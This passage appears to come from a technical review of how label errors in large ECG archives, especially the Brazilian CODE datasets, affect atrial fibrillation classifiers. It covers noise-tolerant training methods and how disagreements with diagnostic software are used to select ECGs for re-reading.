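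In practice the errors are not quite independent, because doubtful tracings tend to produce hedged sentences, which extractors are more likely to misread. This hardly changes the number of correct labels, which would be 940 if all ten extraction errors fell on correct reports and 960 if all ten fell on wrong ones.

With these rates, a perfect extractor would raise the share of correct labels only from 94% to 95%, while halving the errors in the reports would raise it to between 96% and 97%. The 95% for reports is close to the Swedish estimate for AF, and the 99% for the extractor is close to the Brazilian result for AF, so most of the label noise for AF probably comes from misread ECGs. For first-degree block, where the extractor's F1 was 0.729, the extractor may well be the larger source of error.

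The Brazilian test set supports the same conclusion. Two cardiologists read its 827 tracings independently, with a kappa of 0.831 for AF. Kappa and F1 are nearly equal for a rare diagnosis, so this figure can be compared with the extractor's F1 of 0.993. The extractor agreed with a cardiologist about the text more closely than the two cardiologists agreed about the tracings, though only 13 of the 827 tracings showed AF. Ribeiro and colleagues state that their labels contain errors from both text extraction and ECG reading, and they used diagnostic software to help correct some of them after extraction.

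### Whose reading the label records

The 95% in that calculation assumes that a physician wrote or checked the report. Many ECG datasets have labels from elsewhere, and their errors differ:

| Source of the label | What it records | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's free-text report | A physician's reading of this tracing | Misreading, extraction |
| Physician's choice from a fixed list | A physician's reading of this tracing | Misreading, wrong selection |
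| Raw output of diagnostic software | A program's reading of this tracing | The software's own errors, unchecked |
| Hospital diagnosis codes | A diagnosis given to the patient | May not describe this tracing |

Software output is easy to mistake for a physician's report because both use phrases such as "atrial fibrillation with rapid ventricular response". For example, Huang and colleagues treat the MIMIC-IV-ECG reports as cardiologists' opinions, but McKeen and colleagues describe them as generated automatically from machine measurements. The spelling supports McKeen and colleagues, because "fibrillation" is misspelled only twice in 600,000 reports, and people typing that many would have misspelled it far more often.

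If the reports do come from software, the 98% still fairly measures extraction, but the labels reproduce unchecked machine readings. If 10% of the software's AF calls are wrong, as Bae and colleagues found, and 98% are extracted faithfully, about 88% of the AF labels would be right. McKeen and colleagues' network often scored lower on the MIMIC labels than on the Toronto ones, and they suspect that label quality explains part of the gap.

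Other well-known collections have the same mixture. The journal version of *CODE-II* notes that the labels of the large Harvard–Emory database come from GE's 12SL program and that some statements in PTB-XL, a widely used German dataset, may come from the recording device.

Dupulthys, Dujardin and colleagues (2023), in *Single-lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors detects atrial fibrillation*, used software labels and knowingly left the false AF calls in place. Their networks had the unusual task of recognizing from an ECG in normal rhythm that the patient has AF at other times. The researchers took 173,537 ECGs from a Belgian hospital, with the automatic diagnoses stored in its GE database. They counted anyone with at least one AF tracing as an AF patient and used that patient's normal tracings from around the same period as positive examples.

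Dupulthys and colleagues excluded patients from the controls if they had a diagnosis code for AF, a likely mention of it in their notes, or a treatment that suggested it, such as an anticoagulant. This removed many missed cases, but also excluded people who took anticoagulants for other reasons. For the AF group, they cite a false-positive rate of up to 9.3%, from the abstract of Bae and colleagues, and write that they did not correct for it. It is understandable that they cleaned only the controls, since a search of the records can find AF that the software missed. Showing that a tracing was wrongly labeled as AF requires someone to re-read it, because a record that never mentions AF does not prove the label wrong.

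The error rate per ECG may also understate the problem, because this study classified patients, and one false AF call was enough to make a patient's normal tracings count as examples of AF. Bae and colleagues' counts give a specificity of 98.9%. At that specificity, a patient with ten ECGs and no AF has a 10% chance of at least one false AF call, if the errors are independent.

Diagnosis codes would make poor labels for single tracings because a code is assigned to a patient or a hospital stay, and someone with a correct AF code may have a normal ECG on a given day. Dupulthys and colleagues used codes to identify whether a patient had ever been diagnosed with AF, which is a suitable use for them.

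### Choosing from a list

The Minas Gerais service that produced the Brazilian ECGs stopped using free text in 2018. Its cardiologists now select one or more of 66 fixed diagnoses, and the selection is stored as the label, so nobody has to extract labels from text. The diagnoses can be combined, except for "normal", which must be selected alone.

The system checks each choice against the Glasgow program's measurements. If a cardiologist selects sinus tachycardia (fast sinus rhythm) and the measured heart rate is below 100, the system blocks the diagnosis and shows which criterion the tracing does not meet. The cardiologist can then choose another diagnosis or correct the measurement. Gomes reports that an earlier version made readers go through all the measurements before choosing a diagnosis. Every cardiologist who tried it rejected it as too slow, since they recognize the pattern first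 and check the measurements afterwards. The final version lets them work in that order.

The labels are much better because the problems with negation, earlier tracings and personal templates disappear, as do diagnoses that contradict the stored measurements. The resulting dataset has 2,735,269 ECGs from 2019 to 2022 and labels for all 66 diagnoses, compared with six in the older dataset. AF appears on 52,513 of the ECGs (1.9%), close to the 1.8% in the older dataset. The similar shares are consistent with AF having been easy to extract, although the service had expanded to other states in the meantime.

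Readers can still misread ECGs when they select diagnoses from a shared list. Premature beats with hidden P waves can be labeled as AF, because the software that supplies the measurements has trouble with them too. A reader who is sure of a wrong diagnosis can also change the measurement that blocks it. A label that is either selected or not cannot record doubt, and a misclick can now produce a wrong label that no text contradicts. Readers using the same list also disagree with each other. When several cardiologists labeled 8,475 test ECGs from the same 66 diagnoses, they agreed completely on 74.4% of them, though the test set deliberately included rare findings.

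In the new system, the cardiologists see the software's measurements and, according to Gomes, a preliminary automatic report, so their agreement with the software is weaker evidence than it was in the older data.

Audits suggest that the reports improved overall. A senior cardiologist regularly reviews a random sample, and Gomes compared the results for cardiologists who had worked with both systems. The auditor disagreed with 631 of 4,313 reports (14.6%) from 2015 to 2017 and with 191 of 2,213 (8.6%) from 2018 and 2019. The disagreement rate was unusually high in the last two-month period under the old system, at 27.7%, but excluding that period lowers the earlier rate only to 14.0%.

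It is unclear how much of this is due to the fixed list, because the list, the blocking rules and the automatic measurements were introduced together. Disagreement had also been below 8% in two periods of 2016 under the old system. The auditor could see the original report, which makes agreement more likely under both systems. The counts cover every diagnosis, so they do not show whether the cardiologists became better at recognizing AF.

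## What wrong labels do to a classifier

A classifier trained on partly wrong labels can be more or less accurate than those labels. Its accuracy depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but more on whether the errors are random or concentrated in particular kinds of tracing.

### The basic model

Take all the tracings that look like one particular ECG, and let *p* be the share of them that truly show AF. For a clear tracing, *p* is close to 0 or 1. For one with buried P waves, it may be somewhere in between. Now suppose that a fraction *a* of all true AF gets the label "not AF", and a fraction *b* of all other ECGs gets the label "AF". There are two ways for a tracing to get an AF label:

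- It shows AF and the label is right, which happens for a share *p*(1 − *a*) of the look-alikes.
- It does not show AF and the label is wrong, which happens for a share (1 − *p*)*b*.

The share *q* with an AF label is the sum of the two:

*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b* = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*

Training penalizes the network for the gap between its output and the label. The usual penalty over a group of look-alike tracings is smallest when the output equals the share of them labeled AF. Therefore, with enough data, a classifier that fits the labels as well as possible outputs *q*, although its users want *p*.

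The errors narrow the range of the outputs. With *a* = 5% and *b* = 0.2%, a tracing that is certainly AF gets an output of 0.95 instead of 1, and one that is certainly normal gets 0.002 instead of 0. The outputs still rank the tracings in the same order as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1.

The decision threshold does shift. An output threshold *t* corresponds to a true probability of (*t* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*), so a threshold of 0.5 now corresponds to only a slightly higher true probability, 0.525. But if the labels missed 40% of AF, the same threshold would correspond to a true probability of 0.83. If they missed more than half, no output would reach 0.5, and the classifier would never report AF even though it ranked every tracing correctly. Conversely, any threshold below *b* flags every ECG. Researchers can fix both problems by choosing a new threshold on a set of ECGs that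 experts have re-read.

### When AF is rare

The same rates look very different depending on which labels one counts. Among 100,000 ECGs with 1.8% AF, *a* = 5% and *b* = 0.2% give these labels:

| | AF present | AF absent | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled AF | 1,710 | 196 | 10% |
| Labeled not AF | 90 | 98,004 | 0.09% |

Only 286 labels (0.3%) are wrong, but 196 of them are among the 1,906 AF labels. Although the rate *b* is 25 times smaller than *a*, it produces twice as many errors because ECGs without AF outnumber those with it 55 to 1.

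A classifier can avoid repeating the errors in its training labels, even though 10% of the AF labels here are wrong. If every tracing is clear, the formula gives outputs of 0.95 for AF and 0.002 for everything else. A threshold of 0.5 separates these perfectly, so the classifier would repeat none of the 286 errors. But this holds only if *a* and *b* are the same for every tracing, and for AF they are not.

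### Random and systematic errors

*Mitigating Label Noise in ECG Data* (Manouras and Pediaditis, 2025), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, distinguishes two kinds of label noise. In class-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true diagnosis, as in the formula. In feature-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the tracing, so ambiguous or poor recordings get more wrong labels than clear ones. Misread ECGs mostly cause feature-dependent noise.

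Now suppose the same 196 false AF labels are distributed unevenly. Of the ECGs without AF, 250 have frequent premature beats, and physicians labeled 60% of those, or 150, as AF. The other 46 errors fall at random. Across all ECGs without AF, *b* is still 0.2%, but for these 250 it is 60%, so the classifier's output for them is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports AF on all 250, including the 100 that the physicians read correctly, and so makes more false AF calls than the 196 false AF labels in its training data.

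If the physicians had mislabeled 40% of the 250 tracings as AF, the classifier would output 0.4 for them, which is below the 0.5 threshold, and would correctly classify them all as not AF. At this threshold, the classification depends on the majority label among similar tracings. If a service set a lower threshold to catch more AF, a smaller share of wrong labels would be enough to cause the same false alarms.

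More data helps against random errors and makes the systematic ones worse. Imagine a classifier that gives each new ECG the majority label of the similar tracings in its training set. The chance that this majority is wrong depends on the error rate and on the number of similar tracings:

| Similar tracings | 20% have a wrong label | 60% have a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% |
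| 101 | Practically zero | 98% |

With a 20% error rate, correct labels soon outnumber wrong ones as tracings are added. If the error rate is 60%, there is still a fair chance that most labels in a set of five tracings happen to be correct, but almost no chance in a set of a hundred.

Little is known about how often real archives cross that line. The Swedish errors clustered around premature beats, so they were clearly not random. But what the classifier learns depends on the proportion of tracings with frequent premature beats that are labeled AF. The Swedish study could not measure that proportion because it re-read only the tracings that the software had called AF or flutter.

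Shiyovich and colleagues found that about two thirds of hospital patients with true atrial flutter had a diagnosis of AF. Because most of these labels were wrong, a classifier trained on them would learn to call typical flutter AF, and adding more flutter ECGs from the same wards would only increase its confidence in that error. The sample is small, but this may be the clearest case in which a classifier would learn a physician's habit instead of a fact about the rhythm.

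Missed AF is also unevenly spread. Bae and colleagues found more of it at fast heart rates. If most very fast AF in an archive is labeled "sinus tachycardia", the network will learn to label it that way too, even if it recognizes AF well at 80 beats a minute.

### Memorizing individual errors

The formula describes a network with unlimited data, which can only learn what similar tracings have in common. A real network has a limited number of ECGs and enough adjustable settings to fit many of them individually. It can therefore learn a wrong label for one tracing even when similar tracings are all labeled correctly.

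A network tends to memorize wrong labels late in training. At first, thousands of correctly labeled AF tracings push its adjustments in the same direction, and a few mislabeled ones have little influence. Once the network fits the easy tracings, they produce almost no further adjustment, and the mislabeled ones drive a growing share of the changes that remain. The network can fit those wrong labels only by using details peculiar to each recording, such as a burst of muscle noise. It may then misread new ECGs that share those details.

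Researchers usually limit memorization by stopping training when results on a separate validation set no longer improve. This works against accidental errors but does little against systematic ones, because a validation set from the same archive contains premature beats mislabeled in the same way, and a network that reproduces those errors scores better. A network that has memorized a wrong label also outputs that label, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. Searches for wrong labels therefore have to use predictions on ECGs left out of training.

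The Chalmers thesis shows how much random label errors can harm a classifier in practice. Manouras and Pediaditis used half of CODE-15%, a public subset of the Brazilian dataset, and kept only ECGs labeled either as normal or with exactly one of six diagnoses, including AF. They changed 20% or 40% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. In the "symmetric" version, each altered label was equally likely to become any other class. In the "asymmetric" version, they used swaps chosen with a cardiologist, such as AF to normal or sinus tachycardia to AF.

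Each network's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random ECG with a diagnosis above a random one without that diagnosis, averaged over the classes. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Errors added to the training labels | Ordinary training | Stochastic co-teaching | Self-learning | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Symmetric, 20% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
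| Symmetric, 40% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Symmetric errors do not change the order of the ideal outputs, so by the formula alone the ordinary network's AUROC should have stayed at 0.93. It fell to 0.83 when 20% of the labels were wrong. The drop must come from limited data and memorization, which the formula leaves out. Memorization is also the explanation given in the thesis.

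These error rates are much higher than those in a routine archive. In the example above, 0.3% of all labels were wrong. Even if AF made up a tenth of the thesis's training set, the 20% symmetric setting would make 27% of the AF labels wrong, compared with 10% in the example. Manouras and Pediaditis chose high rates because they believed low rates do not typically affect a network trained with the usual precautions against overfitting.

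### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

The other three methods in the table are meant to limit the damage during training. All of them rely on networks learning the common patterns first, so they start with a few rounds of ordinary training before treating any labels as possibly wrong.

Stochastic co-teaching trains two networks together. Each one selects the tracings whose labels it rates as likely, and the other learns only from those. Because the two networks start from different random settings, they are less likely to memorize the same errors. DivideMix also uses two networks, but it keeps the tracings with suspect labels and replaces those labels with the networks' predictions.

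Self-learning changes labels using a single network. For each diagnosis, it selects 16 tracings as prototypes because they resemble many others with the same label, as measured by the network's internal features. If another tracing closely matches the prototypes of a diagnosis that differs from its original label, it gets that diagnosis as a corrected label. Training then gives equal weight to the original and corrected labels.

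On the Brazilian data, self-learning and co-teaching recovered about half or more of the performance lost to label errors in most settings. DivideMix scored only 0.82 even without added errors, and the thesis suggests that the method's design is better suited to images. On PTB-XL, the German dataset, self-learning was clearly best. With 40% symmetric errors it scored 0.86, against 0.74 for ordinary training.

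Self-learning no longer helped when Manouras and Pediaditis moved from artificial label errors to real ones. They tested it on 284,161 ECGs from Akershus University Hospital in Norway, with heart failure labels taken from diagnosis codes, and it scored 0.80, the same as ordinary training. The labels may have contained few errors, or errors of a kind that the method cannot fix.

Gallego Vázquez, Breuss and colleagues found a similar result in an earlier study of the same method, *Label noise and self-learning label correction in cardiac abnormalities classification* (2022). They pooled about 88,000 ECGs from six public sources and trained a network to recognize 30 diagnoses. They added errors to 10% to 30% of the training labels by changing abnormal diagnoses to sinus rhythm and an equal number of sinus rhythm labels to abnormal diagnoses. Label correction beat ordinary training only when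 they added errors to at least 20% of the labels, and the gain at high error levels was about 3% on a score that penalizes harmful mistakes more heavily. With no added errors, correction lowered the score by about 0.01 from 0.73.

The test labels in that study also contained errors, which favors a network that reproduces the uncorrected labels. For a cleaner comparison, Gallego Vázquez and colleagues ran the method on images of handwritten digits with known labels. With random errors in 30% of the labels, ordinary training still gave 96% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 92% when the errors were biased towards one class. Correction brought both back to 97% or 98%. When 20% or fewer of the labels were wrong, neither kind of error reduced accuracy much.

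They also asked three cardiologists to judge the labels of 50 ECGs that the method had relabelled, without telling them which label was the original. The cardiologists thought that 52%, 66% and 52% of the original labels needed changing, but they accepted the new label in only 38%, 34% and 46% of cases. So the method was good at finding doubtful labels but poor at replacing them. It probably made about as many acceptable labels wrong as it corrected, and it had changed the labels of 13% of the training set. It would have been better to use its output to choose ECGs for a cardiologist to re-read.

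AF and flutter were among the diagnoses it often swapped wrongly. Most of the new AF labels look more sensible, though. They went to ECGs from Ningbo in China, the only one of the six sources with no AF labels. It's hard to believe that a collection of that kind contained no AF, and with correction the network confused AF with flutter less often. One hospital's systematic errors can be corrected if the other hospitals in the pool label the same pattern differently.

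Within a single archive there is no such contrast. If most tracings with frequent premature beats are labeled AF, they form a dense group of similar tracings, and self-learning selects prototypes from such groups. Some of them could become prototypes for AF, and the method would then change the labels of similar tracings that physicians had read correctly. Co-teaching might discard those correct labels because both networks would assign them a low probability.

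Neither study tested this. Even the asymmetric errors in the Chalmers thesis were random within each diagnosis, so a normal ECG with perfect P waves was as likely to be mislabeled "AF" as one with many early beats. The good results with artificial errors are therefore little evidence of how a classifier handles the errors that matter most for AF.

### Keeping the disagreement in the label

Another approach, partial label learning, allows a tracing to have more than one candidate label. If one reader calls a tracing AF and another calls it sinus tachycardia, both labels are kept, and the network estimates during training which is more likely. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (Rahmani, Hashemi and Etemad, 2025) tested nine such methods on the 827 Brazilian test ECGs, which had readings from six people, ranging from a medical student to cardiologists.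 The readers disagreed on 12.6% of the tracings.

The best method had an overall F1 score of 0.779, against 0.709 for ordinary training. But the latter had a standard deviation of 0.129 over three runs, so the gain could easily be luck. For AF, ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.500, equivalent to guessing, and eight of the nine methods did no better. The ninth reached 0.586, which is barely useful.

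Rahmani and colleagues suggest the readers' disagreement about AF as an explanation. A simpler explanation is that only 13 of the 827 tracings show AF, which left about ten for training. Ten examples are too few to learn a rhythm reliably, so the study is better read as a test of training with very little data.

Rahmani and colleagues found large gains with artificial ambiguity on bigger datasets. When they added random false candidate labels to half of the training ECGs in PTB-XL, the best method's F1 was 0.638, against 0.432 for ordinary training. But all the methods rely on the correct label being among the candidates, and Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that real annotation errors may leave it out. If the software and the physician both mistakenly call a tracing AF, then AF is the only candidate, and the classifier is trained on the error as if it were certain.

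Dangeti, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Explainability as a Training-Time Reliability Signal for Efficient ECG Classification*, try to separate useful hard cases from unreliable ones. They start with a method that saves computing time by dropping tracings once the network has learned them. The remaining tracings are difficult, either because the pattern is subtle or because the recording or label is bad. For each one, the researchers map which parts of the ECG most influenced the output. They skip the tracing if the influence is spread thinly over the recording, and return to the full dataset only in the last round of training.

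Across three datasets and three network designs, the filter raised the F1 score, averaged over the diagnoses, by 0.002 to 0.010 and reduced the training work by 5% to 19%. A stricter filter lowered one network's F1 on PTB-XL from 0.649 to 0.592, presumably because it also removed hard cases that were useful for training. Gains this small are not evidence that the skipped tracings had wrong labels. The filter also seems badly suited to false AF, since a network that mistakes an early beat for AF may well base its output on that beat, which would produce a sharply focused map that passes the filter.

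### More labels or better labels

A classifier trained on many imperfect labels can outperform one trained on a few expert labels. In *Detecting Atrial Fibrillation in ICU Telemetry data with Weak Labels*, Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2021) had only a limited number of expert labels for continuous heart recordings of intensive-care patients. They trained a model on public ECG data and used it to label more than 60,000 segments of their own recordings. A new network trained on those segments detected AF more than 30% better than one trained on the expert labels alone.

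The comparison used a small set of expert labels, so it does not show that machine labels are as good as an equal number of expert labels. The new network can also learn any mistake that the first model makes consistently. The approach makes most sense where expert labels are scarce. They are becoming less scarce in intensive care, where *A Dataset and Benchmarks for Atrial Fibrillation Detection from Electrocardiograms* (2025), by a team that includes some of the same researchers, provides a labeled public dataset.

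In *Learning From Alarms*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2022) went much further in the same direction, using error-prone arrhythmia alarms from bedside monitors to label eight million recordings of the pulse wave, measured with light through the skin. Their training method, designed to withstand wrong labels, outperformed methods taken from a competition on noisy labels.

Abreu and colleagues disagree in *CODE-II*, arguing that label quality and a meaningful set of diagnoses "may prove more important than dataset size alone". Their dataset, which uses a fixed list of 66 diagnoses, is a good place to look for evidence.

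Their scaling experiment, however, varied only the size of the training set. They trained the same network on subsets of 1,000 to about 1,050,000 patients, with one ECG per patient and three runs per size, and tested every version on the same 8,475 ECGs. Performance rose steeply up to about 15,000 patients and slowly after that. Because all the subsets had labels of the same quality, the experiment shows diminishing returns from extra data but not whether better labels would have helped more.

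How much the returns from more training data diminish depends on the measure. A network trained on 15,000 patients had an average AUROC of 0.951, and one trained on the full dataset, with about 140 times as many patients, had only a slightly higher AUROC of 0.978. Average precision, which summarizes PPV over all levels of sensitivity, rose more, from 0.410 to 0.561. It is affected more by false alarms in rare diagnoses, and the additional data clearly helped with those diagnoses.

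The argument for label quality relies on a different comparison, in which the CODE-II network beat networks trained on other collections, some of them larger. Those networks also differed in design and training method. One had trained on 9.1 million ECGs that, according to Abreu and colleagues, included the CODE-II tracings. They also say that comparable networks trained on the older Brazilian dataset gained little, but that dataset has six diagnoses instead of 66. Any of these differences could explain the result.

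The Chalmers experiment gives the claim some indirect support, but only for very bad labels. Wrong labels on 20% of the ECGs lowered the ordinary network's AUROC by 0.08 to 0.10, about three times the CODE-II network's drop with 140 times fewer patients. The two experiments used different diagnoses and test sets, and 20% is far above a real archive's error rate.

A direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same ECGs, once with the original labels and once with expert-corrected labels, at several training-set sizes. Results for AF would have to be reported separately, because the CODE-II curves average over all 66 diagnoses. The full network already does well on AF, with an average precision of 0.950, and the dataset has more than 50,000 ECGs labeled AF. With that many examples, random errors should largely cancel out, and correcting the systematic ones would probably help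 more than collecting another million ECGs.

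## Choosing ECGs for re-reading by disagreement with diagnostic software

Two million ECGs are too many to re-read, so a group correcting its training labels has to choose which ones to check. Ribeiro and colleagues ran the Glasgow diagnostic software over their whole Brazilian collection, CODE (Clinical Outcomes in Digital Electrocardiology), and compared its output with the cardiologists' reports. They kept the label when the two agreed. Fixed rules settled most of the disagreements, and people re-read the remaining ECGs.

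CODE has 2,322,513 ECGs from 1,676,384 patients, and 41,862 of the ECGs have an AF label. Each ECG was read by only one of 14 cardiologists, according to Paixão, Lima and colleagues (2021) in *Electrocardiographic Predictors of Mortality*. For most of the ECGs, the only second reading came from the software.

*CODE-II* reports that more than 50 research groups have access to the dataset and that CODE-15%, its public subset, has been downloaded more than 59,000 times. Label errors that the procedure missed can therefore end up in many other groups' classifiers.

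### The procedure, branch by branch

For each ECG and each of the six diagnoses, the procedure starts from three yes-or-no inputs:

- The cardiologist's diagnosis, as a program extracted it from the free-text report.
- The Glasgow program's diagnostic statement.
- The Minnesota code, which the Glasgow program also produces. This is a numbered classification of ECG findings, created in 1960 so that researchers could compare populations.

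The three sources use different vocabularies. Ribeiro, Paixão and colleagues (2019), in *Tele-electrocardiography and Bigdata*, describe how the team first mapped the categories onto each other. After that, AF has eight possible combinations:

| Cardiologist | Glasgow statement | Minnesota code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF | AF | AF | AF |
| AF | AF | No AF | AF |
| AF | No AF | AF | AF |
| No AF | AF | No AF | Not AF |
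| No AF | No AF | AF | Not AF |
| No AF | No AF | No AF | Not AF |
| AF | No AF | No AF | Unsettled |
| No AF | AF | AF | Unsettled |

A cardiologist's diagnosis is accepted if at least one automatic output supports it, while a diagnosis made by only one automatic output is disregarded. Paixão (2021), who coordinated the manual review, calls the two unsettled combinations the "zona cinzenta" (gray zone) in her doctoral thesis, *Bigdata e tele-eletrocardiografia*.

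The two automatic outputs that agree in the last row both come from one program analyzing one recording. If the program overlooks the P waves, the statement and the code will probably both be wrong. It therefore makes sense to leave this combination undecided rather than settle it by majority.

Three further steps deal with the gray zone:

1. Reject any diagnosis that the software's measurements contradict.
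2. Re-read 100 ECGs per abnormality, and use the results to write rules for accepting more diagnoses without review.
3. Have people re-read whatever is left.

The measurement rules apply to the other five diagnoses. They reject fast sinus rhythm if the heart rate is below 100, slow sinus rhythm if it is above 50, bundle branch block if the QRS complex lasts less than 115 milliseconds, and first-degree block if the PR interval is under 190 milliseconds. The last two limits are a little looser than the usual 120 and 200, presumably to allow for measurement error. AF has no such rule because it is defined by the absence of P waves and of a regular pattern of heartbeats, and no single interval can exclude it.

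After the 100-ECG reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues accepted all the remaining cardiologist diagnoses of right bundle branch block, first-degree block, and slow or fast sinus rhythm. They accepted the remaining AF diagnoses only if the spacing of the beats varied by more than a set amount.

That left 34,512 ECGs. Medical students re-read them over several months, supervised by a cardiologist with experience in reading ECGs.

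### How many disagreements anyone re-read

Most disputed diagnoses never reached a human reviewer. Ribeiro and colleagues' counts for each step add up to about 169,000. The measurement rules rejected about 54,000 (32%), the acceptance rules let through about 81,000 (48%), and the students re-read the remaining 34,512 (20%). These shares are approximate because one ECG can have several disputed diagnoses. They also exclude cases in which one automatic output stood alone, which the article does not count.

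The acceptance rules produced a large part of the final labels:

| Diagnosis | ECGs with the label | Accepted by rule without software support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | 63,528 | 26,033 | 41% |
| First-degree heart block | 35,759 | 13,645 | 38% |
| AF | 41,862 | 14,604 | 35% |
| Slow sinus rhythm | 37,949 | 12,200 | 32% |
| Fast sinus rhythm | 49,872 | 14,604 | 29% |

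If these figures are right, about a third of the CODE labels for each of these diagnoses depend on one cardiologist's reading and a program's extraction of it, even though the software disagreed and no one re-read the ECGs.

### The extra rule for AF

The AF rule accepts a cardiologist's unsupported diagnosis if the standard deviation of the NN intervals is "higher than 646". NN intervals are the gaps between successive normal beats, and in AF they are effectively the RR intervals. The standard deviation measures how much the gaps vary. Using it is reasonable because AF makes the gaps irregular, but Ribeiro and colleagues give no unit for the 646.

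The limit of 646 does not make sense in milliseconds. A standard deviation that large would require something like half the gaps between heartbeats to last 0.3 seconds and the other half 1.6 seconds. If the gaps in an AF tracing are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.1 seconds, their standard deviation is only about 170 milliseconds. A limit of 646 milliseconds would therefore exclude nearly all AF, and the rule could not have accepted thousands of diagnoses. If the unit were recorded samples, the limit would be even higher, at more than one second, because the machines took 300 to 600 samples per second.

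One guess is that the number is a variance, the square of the standard deviation. The limit would then be about 25 milliseconds, or 3% of the average gap between beats at 75 beats a minute, and almost any slightly uneven rhythm would pass. Another guess is that the number is in tenths of a millisecond, which would give a more plausible limit of 65 milliseconds.

The count of 14,604 is doubtful too, because the article gives it for both AF and fast sinus rhythm. Two unrelated counts that large are unlikely to match exactly, so one is probably a copying error. The preprint, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), *Automatic Diagnosis of the Short-Duration 12-Lead ECG using a Deep Neural Network*, also gives the threshold without a unit and repeats the count, and the supplement doesn't explain either problem.

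Some evidence suggests that the AF count is the wrong one. If it were right, the Glasgow program would have missed at least 35% of the ECGs finally labeled AF. In the studies that could count missed AF, other programs missed 9% to 17%, which would be about 3,800 to 7,100 ECGs here. Paixão and colleagues report 4,343 AF tracings in the manual review, which they say included every diagnosis made only by the cardiologist.

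But the 4,343 may be only what remained after the rule had accepted the rest. An unusually large number of AF diagnoses may also have been unsupported because many were wrong, either in the report or through extraction. Paixão and colleagues tested their text extractor on 4,557 reports and found a PPV of only 81% for AF. This is much worse than the F1 score of 0.993 that Ribeiro and colleagues obtained on the same number of reports. The two articles describe different kinds of extractor, which may explain the gap, and it remains unclear which count is correct.

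Whatever the unit, the rule separates irregular rhythms from regular ones, and the rhythm most commonly mistaken for AF is also irregular. This weakness matters more than the misprint. For example, if one beat in a steady rhythm of 75 beats a minute comes 0.3 seconds early and a slightly long pause follows, the standard deviation over a dozen gaps between beats is about 100 milliseconds, which exceeds both workable limits.

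Suppose a cardiologist mistakes such a tracing for AF and the Glasgow program correctly reports sinus rhythm with a premature beat. The disagreement exposes the error, but the rule then accepts the AF diagnosis because the beats are irregular, and nobody looks at the tracing again. The rule does send other mislabeled tracings to the students, such as a steady sinus rhythm labeled AF although its report mentions AF only to exclude it.

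### Why the errors have to be independent

A disagreement between the software and a physician can reveal an error by one only if the other reads the ECG correctly. Suppose the software wrongly calls AF on 100 ECGs, and a physician who hasn't seen its output misreads 5% of them, no more often than other ECGs. The physician then also calls AF on five of the 100, and those five enter the training set labeled as AF without being flagged for re-reading. The other 95 are flagged as disagreements.

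If the physician sees the software's suggestion first and accepts 47% of its false calls, as the Swedish primary care doctors did, the software and the report share 47 errors that comparing them cannot find. That is nine times as many missed errors as before, although the software's accuracy has not changed.

Even a physician who reads alone is likely to share more than 5% of the software's false calls, because some tracings are misleading for physicians and software alike. The GPs in the English screening trial wrongly called AF on three of the 10 tracings that the software had also wrongly called AF, compared with 8% of all tracings without AF. But 10 tracings is a very small sample, and cardiologists would probably have done better than the GPs.

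The effect on the labels is greatest where AF is rare. The last column below assumes 100,000 ECGs with 1.8% AF and a program with the 88% sensitivity and 98.9% specificity from the Korean hospital series of Bae and colleagues. It finds 1,584 AF cases and makes about 1,080 false AF calls. The physician confirms 90% of the true cases in every row.

| Physician | Shared errors per 100 false AF calls | Found by disagreement | Agreed AF labels that are wrong |
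|---|---|---|---|
| Reads alone, errors independent | 5 | 95 | 4% |
| Reads alone, misled by the same tracings | 30 | 70 | 19% |
| Sees the software's suggestion | 47 | 53 | 26% |

A program with fewer false alarms would lower all three percentages, so they are not estimates for CODE. But with the same program and the same "accept if both agree" rule, the share of wrong labels rises from one in 25 to one in four as the physician's errors become more closely related to the software's.

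### What the dates confirm

The cardiologists who wrote the CODE reports could not have copied the Glasgow program's reading. Their reports date from 2010 to 2016, and Ribeiro and colleagues state that the telehealth service added the program to its reporting system only in December 2017.

The supplement dates the newest 5% of the records from October 2016 to June 2017, so the collection must extend beyond 2016. Paixão also dates the free-text reports to 2006–2017. This discrepancy does not affect the argument, because June 2017 is still six months before the program arrived.

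In CODE, the software's reading is therefore a real second opinion on the cardiologist's. The 47% from Sweden doesn't apply, because the cardiologists had no suggestion from this program to accept. The errors they share with the software should come mostly from tracings that are hard for both, so the first two rows of the table are the relevant ones. The sources do not contain the figures needed to place CODE between those two rows. Getting them would require experts to re-read ECGs on which the cardiologist and the software had agreed, which the procedure does not include.

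The software version is less certain than the dates. Ribeiro and colleagues name release 28.5, from January 2014, whereas Paixão and colleagues and the CODE database article by Ribeiro and colleagues name release 28.4.1, from June 2009. If release 28.5 is correct, the program was nearly identical to version 28.5.1, which Lindow and colleagues tested in Sweden. In that test, 69% of the false AF calls were on ECGs with premature beats. Errors shared by the software and physicians in CODE would then be most likely on such ECGs, which physicians also find hard to read.

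The comparison would be much less useful on the newer ECGs in *CODE-II*, because the system blocks diagnoses that contradict the Glasgow measurements. This prevents some disagreements, including some in which the cardiologist would have been right. Researchers repeating the procedure elsewhere should first check whether physicians saw the software's suggestions when writing their reports. If they did, running a different program over the archive would probably reveal more than comparing the reports with the original output.

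### AF that both readers missed

An ECG gets the label "not AF" without review if neither the cardiologist nor the software reports AF. These ECGs make up the vast majority of the collection and include every case of AF that both missed.

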